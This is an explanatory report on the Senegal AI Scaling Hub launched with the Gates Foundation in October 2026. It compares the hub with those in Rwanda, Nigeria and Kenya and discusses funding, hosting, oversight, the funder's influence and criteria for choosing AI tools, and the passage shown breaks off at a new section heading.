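# The Senegal AI Scaling Hub and the work of moving AI from pilots into everyday use

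## What was launched in Dakar on 29 October 2026

The government of Senegal and the Gates Foundation, the American philanthropy that Bill Gates chairs, launched the Senegal AI Scaling Hub in Dakar on 29 October 2026. The joint programme aims to move artificial intelligence (AI) tools from small trials into wide use, with health and agriculture among its first sectors. The foundation backs similar hubs in Rwanda and Nigeria and has discussed one with Kenya. Koussa reports in *Mondialisation de l’IA : la Fondation Gates annonce un investissement* that it has also pledged at least $1 billion over two years for AI that suits the needs of poorer people.

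The fullest account of the launch is Ba (2026), *Sénégal et Fondation Gates lancent à Dakar un hub pour déployer l’IA*, which the news site Senego published the same day. Ba takes the main speech second-hand from another outlet, thieydakar. In it, Boubacar Roger Thiam, the official in charge of promoting the digital economy and partnerships, described the hub as a framework for coordinating knowledge, effort and resources. It is meant to bring together researchers, start-ups, established companies and students around tools designed by people in Senegal. Thiam also urged young and old to sign up and learn the skills, and he spoke of recruitment into new kinds of work, not all of it "glamour". Ba does not explain what people would sign up for.

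The other speaker Ba names is Gabi Adotevi, a senior programme officer for digital public infrastructure (the shared state systems, such as digital identity, payments and data exchange, on which many services run). Ba does not say who employs him. Adotevi told the audience to expect the effects gradually, over the next few years, through the digital services that people use.

The launch took place on Thursday 29 October 2026. Ba's article appeared that day, and Xalima's *Intelligence artificielle : le Sénégal veut passer des ambitions aux applications concrètes* (2026), published the following night, gives the same date. English-language sources may place the launch in November, probably because English-language coverage came a week later, with Whitehead's *Senegal and Gates Foundation Launch AI Scaling Hub in Dakar* (2026) on 6 November.

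### A second event on the same day

The foundation also held a Goalkeepers event in Dakar on 29 October, the first in the city. Goalkeepers is its series of public events on global health and development, and the best-known edition takes place in New York each September. According to THISDAY's *How Gates Foundation is Championing AI to Address Africa’s Development Challenges* (2026), innovators, policymakers and development organisations met at the Museum of Black Civilisations under the theme "Make This Matter: AI, Equity, and the Choice We Can't Delay". Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, talked about software that checks her decisions during a consultation. In a part of the programme on African languages, Mamadou Ly, who runs the Senegalese education organisation ARED, talked about the difficulties children in Senegal face.

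The hub's launch and the Dakar edition of Goalkeepers share a city, date, funder and subject, but this is the only evidence that the government and the foundation unveiled the hub at Goalkeepers. Ba does not mention Goalkeepers in the launch report, and the Gates Foundation's *Goalkeepers Events* (2026), a calendar page from September, gives the date of the Dakar edition but no programme. The two may have been one event, or two events that the foundation timed to share guests and press. It is safer to treat them as separate until a programme or a fuller report turns up.

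### What a scaling hub does

An AI scaling hub is a national body, backed by the Gates Foundation, that picks AI tools and helps put them into wide use. The term entered the news in April 2025, when the foundation and the Rwandan government agreed to set up the first hub, as Devex reported in *Gates Foundation to fund AI scaling hubs in Africa*. Digital Watch's *Nigeria launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation* describes the Nigerian hub as a body that brings mature tools into national use rather than starting isolated pilot projects of its own.

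A pilot is a small, time-limited trial of a tool, usually funded by a grant. Scaling means moving the tool into routine use by many people, with lasting funding and an owner accountable for it. A Senegalese project shows how much work this takes, which is easy to underestimate.

Mame Marème Fall, of the organisation Kajou Senegal, won a foundation grant for a health information service for rural people. The Gates Foundation's *My Daily Health* describes a service in which a large language model, an AI system trained on text to answer questions in ordinary language, helps build a database of health information. People question it through a chatbot, either by typing or by speaking French or Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal. Because many villages have poor internet connections, the team also stores the content on microSD cards, which let people use it offline on their mobile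 phones. To test the service, the team planned to have experts judge the answers, and to hand out 1,000 cards and survey their users, according to Global Grand Challenges, the network that runs the grant scheme.

If the experts find the answers accurate and the users like them, the service is a successful pilot, but almost none of the work of scaling it has begun. Someone has to pay for a hundred thousand cards, and then for the next hundred thousand. Health advice changes and clinics move or close, so someone has to replace the content on cards already in people's phones, many of them in places the internet barely reaches, which is why the service uses cards. Experts have to keep checking the answers. A nurse who hears a patient repeat bad advice from the chatbot needs someone to call. An organisation, perhaps the health ministry or a company under contract, has to own the service after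 the grant runs out. This work is mostly budgeting, logistics and administration, with very little AI research, and a hub is worth having if it gets that work done for several tools at once. Nothing in the launch coverage suggests that the Senegalese hub has chosen this particular tool; it is only an example here.

People describe the Senegalese hub in somewhat conflicting ways. Its name and stated purpose are about moving from experiment to wide deployment, but Ba also writes that the ambition is to go beyond using existing solutions and create tools that Senegalese people design and that could spread across Africa. New tools start with pilots, and most fail there, whereas a scaling body would ideally begin with tools that have already succeeded in pilots. One organisation can both invent and deploy tools, but money and staff used for invention are not available for deployment, and invention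 tends to be more attractive.

### The agreement of September 2025

The hub came out of two years of contact between President Bassirou Diomaye Faye and Bill Gates. They first met in 2024 on the sidelines of the United Nations General Assembly. Njoya and Quenum report that the two men agreed there to widen cooperation in areas such as AI for agriculture, sanitation and digital innovation. By April 2025 the Gates Foundation was discussing a scaling hub with Senegal, as well as with Kenya and Nigeria, according to the Bantu Gazette. Faye and Gates met again in New York on 24 September 2025, during the next Assembly, and the presidency announced a partnership worth more than $10 million.

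The agreement has three parts, according to the presidency's statement quoted in Biometric Update's *Gates Foundation fuels Senegal's digital transformation*: a universal digital identity, an AI hub for health and agriculture, and a "Delivery Unit to ensure transparency and efficiency". The parts were the same at the launch thirteen months later, though the identity scheme now came under the broader heading of digital public infrastructure. A delivery unit is a small government team that tracks whether projects are on time and going to plan, and this one is to track the state's digital projects.

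The $10 million covers all three parts of the agreement, not just the hub, and neither the presidency's statement nor the launch reports divide it among them. Two of the foundation's other grants in Senegal give a rough idea of the costs. The Gates Foundation's *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change* (2024) records $3.3 million over four years for a delivery unit inside the health ministry. That grant is older than the agreement and separate from it, but if a unit for digital projects cost about the same, it would use a third of the $10 million. In July 2026 the foundation also committed $1.5 million over two years to Senegal Numérique, in Dakar, for digital public infrastructure. This matches the purpose of the agreement's second part, but the grant record, the Gates Foundation's *Senegal Numérique (SENUM-SA)* (2026), does not mention the 2025 agreement, so the money may or may not count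 towards the total. The hub's share could be several million dollars or a good deal less.

### Where the hub fits in Senegal's digital plans

The Senegalese government's record on digital projects helps explain why it would spend scarce donor money on a team that tracks them. Its national digital strategy, the *New Deal Technologique* (2025), is unusually frank about the previous strategy, which ran from 2016 to 2025. It puts that strategy's overall completion rate at 19%. The state had carried out 12% of the 69 projects and 36% of the 28 legal and administrative reforms, despite what the document calls a colossal investment. The *New Deal Technologique* attributes this partly to the lack of a single framework for coordinating, monitoring and evaluating the work, and describes ministries that bought overlapping systems which could not exchange data. These completion rates are the best available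 baseline for the hub, since a scaling programme depends on the state's ability to finish what it starts.

President Faye launched the New Deal Technologique on 24 February 2025. At the ceremony he called digital transformation a necessity and no longer a choice, the Bantu Gazette reported. The strategy runs to 2034 and has four axes (digital sovereignty, online public services, the digital economy, and leadership in Africa), divided into 12 programmes and 50 priority projects. By then the government wants more than 500 certified technology start-ups, 150,000 direct jobs and a digital sector that contributes 15% of national output. It also wants all sensitive data stored on servers in Senegal, which would directly affect AI tools that send patients' questions to computers abroad.

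The budget is 1,105 billion CFA francs, about $2 billion. According to Njoya and Quenum, the authorities had identified 950 billion of it when the foundation signed in September 2025 and still had to find 155 billion. The foundation's contribution is roughly 0.5 per cent of the budget, so the partnership matters to the wider strategy less for its money than for outside expertise and as a signal to other investors. The money matters more to the hub, because no other funder has appeared in the coverage.

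AI has its own objective within the third axis. The government plans to set up legal and ethical rules, build data centres and other computing infrastructure, give Senegal a voice in the international governance of AI, and speed up the passage "From Lab to Market". The last of these aims comes close to describing the hub. Under it, start-ups, researchers and industry would work together to create, finance and deploy AI tools for local needs, including those in agriculture, health, climate and the informal economy. The government had set out this task seven months before the agreement with the foundation, and the agreement supplied a partner and some funding.

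Two more layers, with names that are easy to mix up, sit between the strategy and the hub. Ba assigns the hub to the Senegal Digital Factory, a programme that includes a network of workshops where young people can design and make products with digital technology. Seneweb reported that Thiam, who also spoke at the hub's launch, announced the first workshop for 27 April 2026 at Amadou Mahtar Mbow University in Diamniadio, a new town outside Dakar. The United Nations Development Programme is the partner there, and Ecofin Agency's *Senegal Partners UNDP to Advance AI and Digital Governance* (2026) puts the cost at $1 million.

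The Senegal AI Factory, the flagship component of the Digital Factory, is meant to build the country's own AI capacity and to support start-ups, researchers, companies and public bodies. Bassene reports in *New Deal Technologique : le Sénégal dévoile la « Senegal AI Factory »* that a government delegation presented it in Tokyo in the summer of 2026, at a meeting of countries that support the Hiroshima AI Process, a set of voluntary international principles for advanced AI. allAfrica's *Sénégal* (2026) lists the obstacles as computing power, reliable electricity, trained engineers and data specialists, cybersecurity, data protection and suitable regulation. A hub running AI tools in rural clinics will face most of the same obstacles.

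Ba writes that the hub belongs to the ambition of the AI Factory, which leaves the formal relationship open. The hub could be a department of the AI Factory, or a neighbour with its own management. This matters more than it may seem, because coordination is already a crowded field in Senegal. The government created a Digital Governance Committee in March 2025 to keep the state's digital projects in line with one another, and a National Digital Council of experts advises it, as Quenum (2026), in *Senegal Moves New Technological Deal Into Operational Phase*, explains. The delivery unit will add a third body, and the hub, if Thiam's description holds, a fourth. The post of minister has changed hands as well. Alioune Sall signed the foreword to the New Deal in 2025, and by the time of the launch the minister was Samba Diouf. (AI Hub Senegal, whose co-founder and chairman appears in the OECD's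 *Daouda Tandiang Djiba*, is an older organisation and a different one, despite the name.)

### The earlier plan of 2023

The phrase "From Lab to Market" predates the New Deal and comes from the national AI strategy that the digital ministry published in 2023, under the previous president, Macky Sall. According to the OECD's *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), the strategy had 52 actions up to 2028, in six groups, one of which had this title. The ministry wanted to train about 90,000 people in data science and AI, from students to senior decision-makers. It also planned a national research and training institute, public funding for AI research and start-ups, a shared store of public and private data, an ethics committee, and a national AI cluster due by the end of 2025. The ministry concluded that Senegal had a lively AI scene, but that its researchers,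 entrepreneurs, investors and officials worked apart from one another. Thiam's speech in Dakar three years later addressed the same problem.

It is not entirely clear what became of the plan. It was written to serve the Plan Sénégal Émergent, Sall's development programme, which Faye's government has replaced with Vision 2050. The New Deal reuses the "From Lab to Market" heading and the aim of a legal and ethical framework, so in practice it seems to have absorbed at least part of the older strategy. Yet Senegal's contact point added the 2023 plan to the OECD's policy database in April 2026, more than a year after the New Deal began, which suggests that officials had not abandoned it. It is also unclear whether the cluster was set up on time. According to the database entry, nobody has evaluated the strategy. An evaluation could have helped the hub by showing where Senegalese AI projects got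 stuck in moving from the laboratory into use during the first attempt.

### What the launch coverage leaves out

Ba's report describes the partnership in detail but does not name the institution that will host the hub. It also gives no budget, staffing, list of tools, or target such as a number of clinics or farmers to reach by a certain year. These details may exist, since launch-day articles are short, and the ministry, the state press agency APS or the daily *Le Soleil* may have published more.

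The Gates Foundation has published grants that name a host and a sum for the hubs in Rwanda (*Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, 2025) and Nigeria (*Pan-Atlantic University Foundation*, 2025). No similar record for Senegal's hub had been found by early December 2026. Both earlier grants are dated some months after the hubs were publicly announced, so a gap of a few weeks in Senegal is unremarkable. Senegal also described its general approach to AI in an August 2026 paper for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. Judging by its title, *Governance, sovereign infrastructure and skills development* (2026) explains how the country plans to adopt AI, but the ITU restricts the full text to registered users.

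## Setting up the hub: host, money and control

Before a scaling hub can pick a tool, it needs an organisation to employ its staff, a legal body to hold the grant, a board, and someone to report to. The launch coverage in Senegal does not identify any of these. Rwanda and Nigeria made these choices in 2025, and their experience gives a fair idea of what to expect in Dakar.

### Where a hub can sit

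A ministry is the obvious host because it can give orders and request a budget. A tool that the health ministry adopts should, in principle, reach every public clinic. The digital ministry, however, runs no clinics and employs no farm advisers, so it would have to persuade other ministries to adopt the hub's tools. The state also carried out only 12% of the projects in its last digital strategy, and the digital minister has already changed once since the New Deal began.

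A public agency is a little further from politics. The most likely one in Senegal is Sénégal Numérique, the state's digital company, which already holds a Gates Foundation grant for digital public infrastructure. Its engineers know the state systems that any new tool would have to connect to. But the company also builds systems for the state, so as host it would be choosing between its own products and other people's.

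Universities can run trials and publish disappointing results, and their staff usually stay in their posts longer than ministers. But they have no authority over a clinic, and academics advance their careers more by producing new findings than by keeping a service running for ten years. An independent centre can sign contracts quickly and set its own salaries, which helps it compete with companies for engineers. But it tends to depend on donors' money, and parliament and the state's auditors usually see less of what it does.

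The Gates Foundation does not seem to insist on any one type of host. It has funded a centre in Kigali, a university's foundation in Lagos and a state company in Dakar. Before the hubs existed, it paid a private innovation centre in Lagos for similar work. The foundation's *Co-Creation Hub* (2024) records $1,439,518 over 13 months for spreading digital public infrastructure with the help of AI. The Senegalese government therefore probably has a choice of host.

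### Rwanda

Rwanda chose a host close to its government. The New Times reported that the Rwanda Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution would host the hub and that the foundation was pledging up to $7.5 million over three years. The technology minister, Paula Ingabire, and Trevor Mundel, the foundation's president of global health, signed a memorandum of understanding at a summit in Kigali on 4 April 2025. A memorandum of this kind states what both sides intend to do but normally binds neither to pay.

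The Rwanda Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution dates from 2020, when Rwanda made an agreement with the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meetings. Devex counts 24 such centres worldwide. Accounts of its independence differ. iAfrica places it under the technology ministry, while the centre describes itself as a partnership between the government and the Forum. The centre's job advert, *Head, Artificial Intelligence*, describes a role that reports to the hub's director, serves as the main technical contact for the government and the funders, and advises the ministry on AI policy. The hub's staff are therefore outside the civil service, but part of their job is to serve the ministry.

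More than six months after the signing, the hub was still looking for someone to direct its technical work. A job board for technology non-profits posted the same advert, *Head, Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on 23 October 2025.

It had a list of projects by then. Yves Iradukunda, minister of state in the technology ministry, presented the plans to senators on 16 October 2025. The New Times' *Key projects as Rwanda’s AI hub funding rises to Rwf25bn* (2025) describes five projects:

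- remote medical consultations, with software that assesses symptoms in Kinyarwanda, the national language
- forecasts of demand for Rwanda Medical Supply, the agency that buys the country's medicines
- ultrasound scans that nurses and midwives can take with little training
- advice for small farmers
- automatic marking of primary school tests

Iradukunda expected the first of the five to be operating in 2026, but it is unclear how many were running by late that year.

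Three different sums have been reported for the Rwandan hub. The figure from April 2025 was "up to" $7.5 million. The Gates Foundation's grant record, dated November 2025, lists $7,374,838 over 34 months, which is 98% of that maximum and about $217,000 a month. Iradukunda told the senators that the total was $17.5 million. iAfrica's "over $15 million" is probably a looser version of his claim, since he also said that the original $7.5 million had more than doubled.

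The extra $10 million is not in the hub's grant, although the foundation dated that grant a month after Iradukunda spoke. He may have been counting grants to other organisations that work on the five projects, or money the foundation had promised but not yet granted. It could also have come from another donor, though The New Times attributes the whole sum to the Gates Foundation. Until a record of the extra money is found, $7.4 million is the safer figure for what the hub itself received.

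The grant is modest for five national projects. Even if the hub spent nothing on its own staff and offices, each project would get about $43,000 a month. That could pay for a small team to adapt and test a tool, but would hardly cover running it across a country's clinics or schools. The grant makes most sense as money for preparing the tools, with someone else paying to run them.

### Nigeria

Nigeria divided the roles among more organisations. Its Federal Ministry of Communications, Innovation & Digital Economy signed the memorandum with the foundation in Abuja. The announcement came on 3 June 2025, according to Bilali (2025) in *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub with Gates Foundation to Accelerate Innovation*. The terms were the same as in Rwanda, up to $7.5 million over three years, according to the ministry's *Nigeria Launches AI Scaling Hub in Collaboration with Gates Foundation*.

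Lagos Business School, part of Pan-Atlantic University, hosts the hub. At least some of the hub's grants go through the university, as the Ford Foundation's *Pan-Atlantic University* (2025) shows. A Gates Foundation record from November 2025 lists a grant of $4,625,024 over 35 months to the Pan-Atlantic University Foundation. The record does not name the hub, but the grant is almost certainly the hub's, because it goes to the host university's foundation and its purpose is to set up and operate "a national platform in Nigeria" that scales AI in health, agriculture and education.

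The grant is 62% of the ceiling and works out at about $132,000 a month. The other $2.9 million may come later or may pay for something outside the business school, possibly the Scaling AI for Development Challenge, a competition the government opened together with the hub in June 2026. Oluokun (2026), in *Nigeria inaugurates AI scaling hub, unveils $7.5m fund for public sector innovation*, reported the event as the start of a $7.5 million fund, the same amount the ministry had announced a year before. NCAIR's *NAIS @ 2 Years Impact Story Ecosystem Compilation* (2026), a review from Nigeria's national AI centre, had also listed a $7.5 million hub fund among the country's achievements in April. All three appear to refer to the same pledge. "Fund" is also an overstatement, because the only grant on record pays for running the hub, and any money for the makers of AI tools would have to come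 out of that grant or from elsewhere.

The Nigerian hub was recruiting until the end of January 2026, according to Daily Light Unto Thy Path's *Nigeria AI Scaling Hub Opens Recruitment for Key Roles*, a reposted job notice and so a weaker source than the others. It lists the priorities as maternal health, malaria and education, leaving out agriculture, one of the three sectors in the memorandum. The hub's tools are less clear than Rwanda's. It opened only in late June 2026, so by the end of November it had had about five months to produce any results.

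Nigeria also has a domestic donor. The Aig-Imoukhuede Foundation's *Nigerian AI Scaling Hub* announces the foundation's support for setting up the hub but does not give a sum. The foundation's chairman, the banker Aigboje Aig-Imoukhuede, attended the signing and agreed to join the National AI Trust. CcHUB's *Shaping the Nigeria AI Trust* describes the Trust as a new independent body under a presidential directive. Experts and officials discussed its mandate at meetings in London, Lagos and Abuja. The Trust does not host the hub, which suggests that Nigeria wants to keep the body that considers how to govern AI separate from the one that spreads its use.

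### Kenya

Kenya has no hub, host or hub grant yet, as far as the public record shows. The foundation was discussing a hub in April 2025. A year later it was still "in active discussions" with the government, according to Clarke (2026), who interviewed two of its leaders in Nairobi for *Gates Foundation Deepens Africa Commitment, Betting on Local Institutions and AI*. The foundation has paid for data analysis at the University of Nairobi and sees Kenyatta University's AI centre as a future partner. Clinicians at Penda Health have been using AI in their consultations without a national hub, so a tool can get into use without one, at least within one chain of clinics. It is less clear whether a tool can spread across a whole public health system without a hub.

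Clarke also wrote in spring 2026, about six months before the launch in Dakar, that the foundation had "already established" hubs in Rwanda and Senegal. Similarly, iAfrica called Rwanda's hub operational in October 2025, when it had yet to hire its head of AI. A dated grant, a named director and a first signed contract are much better guides to a hub's progress than words such as "launched" and "established".

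| | Rwanda | Nigeria | Kenya | Senegal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | April 2025 | June 2025 | None known | September 2025 |
| Host | Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution | Lagos Business School | None known | Not public |
| Pledge | Up to $7.5 million | Up to $7.5 million | None known | Part of $10 million or more |
| Hub grant on record | $7,374,838 | $4,625,024 | None known | None found |
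| Average per month | $217,000 | $132,000 | n/a | n/a |
| From signing to grant | About 7 months | About 5 months | n/a | Over 14 months so far |
| Tools | Five projects | Competition for tools | None chosen | Not public |

### What Senegal's share could buy

The Senegalese hub has no known grant record. Only five weeks have passed since the launch, but the agreement dates from September 2025, and Senegal has already waited twice as long since then as Rwanda did between its agreement and its grant. The ceremony in Dakar may, however, correspond to the Nigerian opening of June 2026, which came a year after the signing and seven months after the grant. If so, Senegal's grant may already exist, perhaps under the name of a host that nobody would connect with the hub, as happened in Lagos.

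The $10 million has to cover the hub, digital identity and the delivery unit. A hub on the scale of Rwanda's would use about 74% of it, and one on the scale of Nigeria's about 46%. If the money were split equally, the hub would get $3.3 million, enough for 15 months at Rwanda's rate of spending or 25 months at Nigeria's. A separate budget for the Senegalese hub would show whether it is similar in scale to the other two or smaller.

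The agreement covers only about half a per cent of the national strategy's budget. Even of the 155 billion CFA francs that the government still had to find in September 2025, it is less than 4%, at the rate of about 568 francs to the dollar that Koussa uses. (Readers may come across a smaller gap of $155 million in We Are Tech Africa's *Gates Foundation Commits Over $10 Million to Senegal’s Tech New Deal*. It is probably a slip between currencies, since 155 billion francs is about $273 million.)

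The agreement is also small beside the foundation's two-year pledge of at least $1 billion for AI, which is a hundred times as large. The foundation made the pledge on 15 September 2026 with the tenth annual Goalkeepers report, whose title also gave the Dakar event its theme. allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026) reports that roughly 40% will go to education, including American classrooms, 40% to health, 10% to agriculture, and 10% to shared resources such as language data. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, called the pledge a first instalment that should grow considerably after the two years, according to Bailly (2026), in *IA : la Fondation Gates engage 1 milliard de dollars pour l'Afrique*.

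The Senegalese agreement is a year older than the pledge, and nothing shows that the hub will draw on the new money. It could, since health and agriculture are both on the list, but hubs have been a minor item so far, with the Rwandan and Nigerian grants totalling $12 million. The foundation's programme with OpenAI is to bring AI tools to a thousand African primary care clinics by 2028. Bailly puts it at about $50 million, and the foundation's partnership with the AI company Anthropic at $200 million over four years. A Senegalese clinic might well get its first AI tool through one of these and never deal with the hub, which would leave the government with two channels to coordinate.

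### Who the hub answers to

The organisation that hosts a hub may not control it. In Nigeria, a ministry signed the memorandum, a business school runs the hub, and a university's foundation almost certainly holds the grant. A grant holder normally reports to the donor on how it spends the money. The ministry's influence comes from the memorandum, which is weaker than a grant agreement. If the minister wanted the hub to drop one project and start another, the school would probably have to ask the Gates Foundation first. Rwanda's arrangement is simpler because the centre both hosts the hub and holds the grant, but its head of AI still has to deal with both the government and the funders.

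A board usually settles such conflicts. Neither the two countries' announcements nor the grant records list any board's members, so Senegal has no public model to copy. Rwanda's five projects suggest that the board should include the ministries that would have to put the tools into use. Three of the projects are health tools, one is for farmers and one is for schools, but the ministry that oversees the host is responsible for technology. The people who would have to train nurses, answer complaints and find the money later work in other ministries. If they join the board only after the hub has chosen its tools, they can refuse to adopt those tools, and the hub will have produced another set of pilots. For Senegal, giving the health and agriculture ministries seats on the board therefore matters more than whether the host is a university or an agency.

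Another decision is whether the foundation gets a seat, and whether that seat carries a vote. A funder can reasonably want to see how its money is spent, and an observer's seat is enough for that. A vote would also give the foundation influence over which tools are scaled, which is a particular concern because it has large partnerships with two AI companies. The hub could easily require members to declare such interests and leave the room when those interests are at stake.

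Senegal also has to decide who checks on the hub. The delivery unit comes from the same donor agreement as the hub. If the unit also tracks the hub, the foundation will be paying for both the work and its monitoring. Senegal's 2023 AI strategy included plans for a separate body to govern AI, according to the OECD's database. Such a body, or the state's auditors, could publish a yearly report on the hub that neither the host nor the donor has edited.

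### The argument over the funder's influence

Critics have long objected that the Gates Foundation shapes public priorities without answering to the public. The sociologist Linsey McGoey made this kind of argument in *No Such Thing as a Free Gift* (2015), as did the journalist Tim Schwab in *The Bill Gates Problem* (2023), both before the hubs existed. The New Times, Bilali and Ba quote ministers, officials and foundation staff on the hubs but no critics, so the case against the hubs has to be inferred from the hubs' terms.

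There is some truth to this. Rwanda and Nigeria have different needs, yet two months apart they got the same funding ceiling, the same three-year term and the same three sectors, all long-standing interests of the foundation. Senegal's agreement left out climate and the informal economy, two of the areas in which the New Deal calls for AI tools. A government with several donors could look for another one to fund the rest, and could more easily refuse any one donor's preferences. But Suzman told Clarke that the United States, Britain, France, Germany and others have all cut their aid, and that filling the gap will take years.

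Other details suggest that the foundation's control is limited. Health and agriculture were already in Senegal's strategy when the foundation signed, so it chose from the government's list. Education gets 40% of the new billion but is not among the sectors named in the Senegalese agreement. Agriculture also appears to have been dropped in Nigeria, which, if the job notice is right, suggests that a host can change the plan. The foundation's share of the budget, half a per cent, is too small to buy control of a national strategy. Its influence is likely to be strong inside the hub, where it is the only known funder, and weak outside it.

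Gates begins his defence in the Goalkeepers report by describing a market failure. He writes that people with the greatest needs have the least say over where investment goes, and that companies left to themselves will build the best tools for those who can pay most. This is a good argument for somebody to step in, but it does not show that a private foundation should choose what gets built, so the critics could accept it and still object.

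A better reply from the foundation's leaders is that local institutions make the decisions. Suzman told Clarke that the foundation, which plans to close by 2045, wants partnerships "that are going to outlive us". Paulin Basinga, its Africa director, said that he learns most from the directors in government offices, who know the work better than ministers do. The partners in the OpenAI programme also plan to work out with African leaders how best to use the technology, according to Reuters' *Bill Gates and OpenAI launch Ksh.6B AI health initiative for Africa* (2026). The choice of hosts partly supports this reply, since a Rwandan centre and a Nigerian university hold the grants rather than an American contractor. The reply would be more convincing if the memoranda were public and readers could see who makes the final decisions.

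The governments do not describe themselves as under pressure. Bosun Tijani, the Nigerian minister, said that the partnership strengthens his country's capacity to see that AI is developed responsibly and reaches people fairly. Ingabire stressed that the Rwandan hub builds on ideas already tested, according to PC Tech Magazine's *Rwanda, Gates Foundation Sign MoU to Establish an AI Scaling Hub*. In Dakar, officials spoke of tools designed by Senegalese people. These statements are weak evidence that there was no pressure, because ministers who have just received a grant are unlikely to complain about the donor. They do show that the governments wanted the hubs, and Senegal and Nigeria both had their own AI plans that a hub could serve.

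Perhaps the hardest influence to notice is the assumption that the answer will be an AI tool. Basinga himself warned against this in Nairobi in November 2026, saying that "It is not every time you need to deploy AI" and that technology cannot replace investment in basic services (Capital FM, *Gates Foundation Africa chief Dr. Basinga urges Africa to prioritise practical AI*, 2026). A hub that followed his advice would sometimes conclude that a clinic needs a second nurse or a working refrigerator more than software, but its staff would have little reason to say so because their salaries come from a grant for scaling AI.

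## Choosing which tools to scale

Ba doesn't name any tools that the Senegalese hub will support, and no rules for choosing them have appeared since the launch. The hub will have to be selective because its budget is likely to be smaller than that of Rwanda's hub, which has five projects, and because a bad choice is hard to undo once a ministry has trained a thousand nurses to use the tool.

### Why pilots stop

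Uganda had too many pilots long before the current wave of AI. In the late 2000s, dozens of organisations there were testing mobile phone health services. Mark Tomlinson and colleagues reported in *Scaling Up mHealth* (2013) that about 23 of the 36 projects running in 2008 and 2009 never got past the pilot stage. In January 2012, the director general of health services ordered a halt to digital health projects until the ministry could coordinate them. The halt gave the ministry some control, but it delayed good projects as well as bad ones, and the national eHealth policy did not come out until 2016. A selection procedure provides the same control with less wasted work, because it rejects weak tools before anyone builds projects around them.

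A similar count for AI would help the hub a lot, but there does not seem to be one for African clinics or farms. The Ugandan figure is old and concerns simpler technology, so it is only a rough guide. According to an October 2026 World Bank economic update, which Camara summarises in *De l'adoption à l'adaptation*, AI tools take hold in Africa mainly where people already use digital services, and through channels they already have, such as text messages and WhatsApp. The tools also need electricity and skilled people. Camara gives no figure for how many pilots lasted.

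This is partly because a pilot runs under conditions that its grant creates. The team picks clinics with a keen manager and a working power supply, pays for the phones and data, and sends an engineer when something breaks. The average clinic has none of this, and fewer than half of the health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have dependable power (World Economic Forum, 2025). A good result in ten chosen clinics therefore predicts little about the next five hundred. Namaganda (2026), in *The AI revolution in African healthcare*, raises the same doubt about the foundation's programme with OpenAI, writing that "you can't run AI on hope and goodwill only".

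Incentives probably matter as much. Donors like to pay for new things, so a team that has finished one pilot may find it easier to raise money for another than to keep the first one going. By then the researchers have their paper and the start-up has its prize, so they may have little reason to continue. The ministry used the tool for free and never budgeted for it, so it loses nothing by letting the pilot end.

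### Six questions to ask about a tool

The World Health Organization's *MAPS Toolkit* (2015) is for teams that already have a mobile-health product and need to plan its expansion, including finances, partners and technology. A hub has to start earlier, by asking whether the product is worth having, and it should begin with the questions that are quickest to answer. A week of phone calls can settle whether a problem is real, while collecting good evidence on a tool can take a year.

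**What is the problem?** A useful answer identifies who has the problem, how often it occurs, and how it harms them. "Health posts in this district run out of malaria medicine for 40 days a year" is specific enough, because someone can count the days again after the tool is introduced. "Rural people need better health care" is true, but it fits every health tool, so a hub that accepts it has no basis for choosing and will end up picking whichever tool has the best presentation.

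**Does the problem need AI?** At a Nairobi meeting on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, Basinga warned against using AI where it isn't needed. Developers had entered more than 60 agents in a linked competition. "Sometimes you can actually solve the problem yourself", he told the audience, as Capital FM reported. He still sees a place for AI in getting medicines to clinics, catching clinical mistakes and relieving overworked staff, provided that countries also invest in data, skills and evidence.

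Medicine distribution shows why his warning matters even where AI is promising. A forecasting tool may help a lot if health posts run out of malaria medicine because nobody can predict demand. But if they run out because the district's van has no fuel, the tool will only predict the shortages more precisely, without preventing them. The hub could ask every applicant to describe the best solution without AI and its cost, and then pay only for what the AI adds.

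Scaling programmes seldom consider non-technical fixes. CcHUB, the innovation centre in Lagos, ran a programme for start-ups that asked for a "deeply technical solution, preferably leveraging AI". AI4D, which runs a scaling challenge for African AI tools, told a Nigerian applicant that it could enter provided its product was based on AI. These rules are natural for an AI programme, but they exclude cheaper, non-technical fixes. The Senegalese hub's rules should let it return a problem to the ministry and recommend such a fix, for example buying fuel.

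**Is the tool finished?** AI4D requires a tool to be in use and past the proof-of-concept stage, and CcHUB excluded products that were still ideas. A stricter test is whether people outside the team have used the same version for several months without its makers present. A tool that works well at a ceremony but depends on its founder to answer every call for help is a poor choice, because the founder can support ten clinics but not a thousand.

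**What is the evidence?** The World Economic Forum article warns that health systems risk poor investments because there is so little data on how AI performs in everyday clinics. User numbers show only that people tried a tool. Accuracy on test questions is useful early evidence, but it is better to know that nurses follow the tool's advice, and better still that patients do well as a result.

Success rates can also mislead. The Royal Academy of Engineering credits a Senegalese tutoring platform, which may or may not use AI, with a 97.2% graduation success rate. Judging the platform's effect requires knowing how similar pupils did without it, since children whose families seek out tutoring might well have passed anyway.

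A tool chosen for scaling should have a public department with staff and a budget to own it, and a named official who agrees in writing to take it over. A minister's letter of support is worth much less, since ministers change.

Senegal's electronic patient record is not an AI tool, but it has a clear owner. The health ministry runs it, and the ministry's secretary general chairs the committee that follows its rollout. According to allAfrica's *Digitalisation des services de santé* (2026), the system held records for 834,810 patients by 30 November 2026, or about one in twenty people in the country. It had also recorded 2.8 million billed services but only 310,000 medical services and prescriptions. This suggests that clinics use the system far more for billing than for care, so many of the medical histories that an AI tool might rely on would be incomplete or missing.

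**What will it cost at full size?** The estimate should cover a year of national use, including training, repairs, data and AI model fees, because the price of a pilot is a poor guide. A tool that costs $50 a month per clinic would cost $600,000 a year in a thousand clinics, almost a quarter of the annual funding from the Rwandan hub's grant.

Part of the bill for an AI tool will probably be in foreign currency. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, explain that cloud providers mostly charge in dollars and expect payment by bank card, while many African businesses rely on mobile money. Senegal's currency is fixed against the euro, which protects it from the sudden devaluations that have hit Nigerian firms, but its exchange rate with the dollar can still change.

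### Mature tools or local ones

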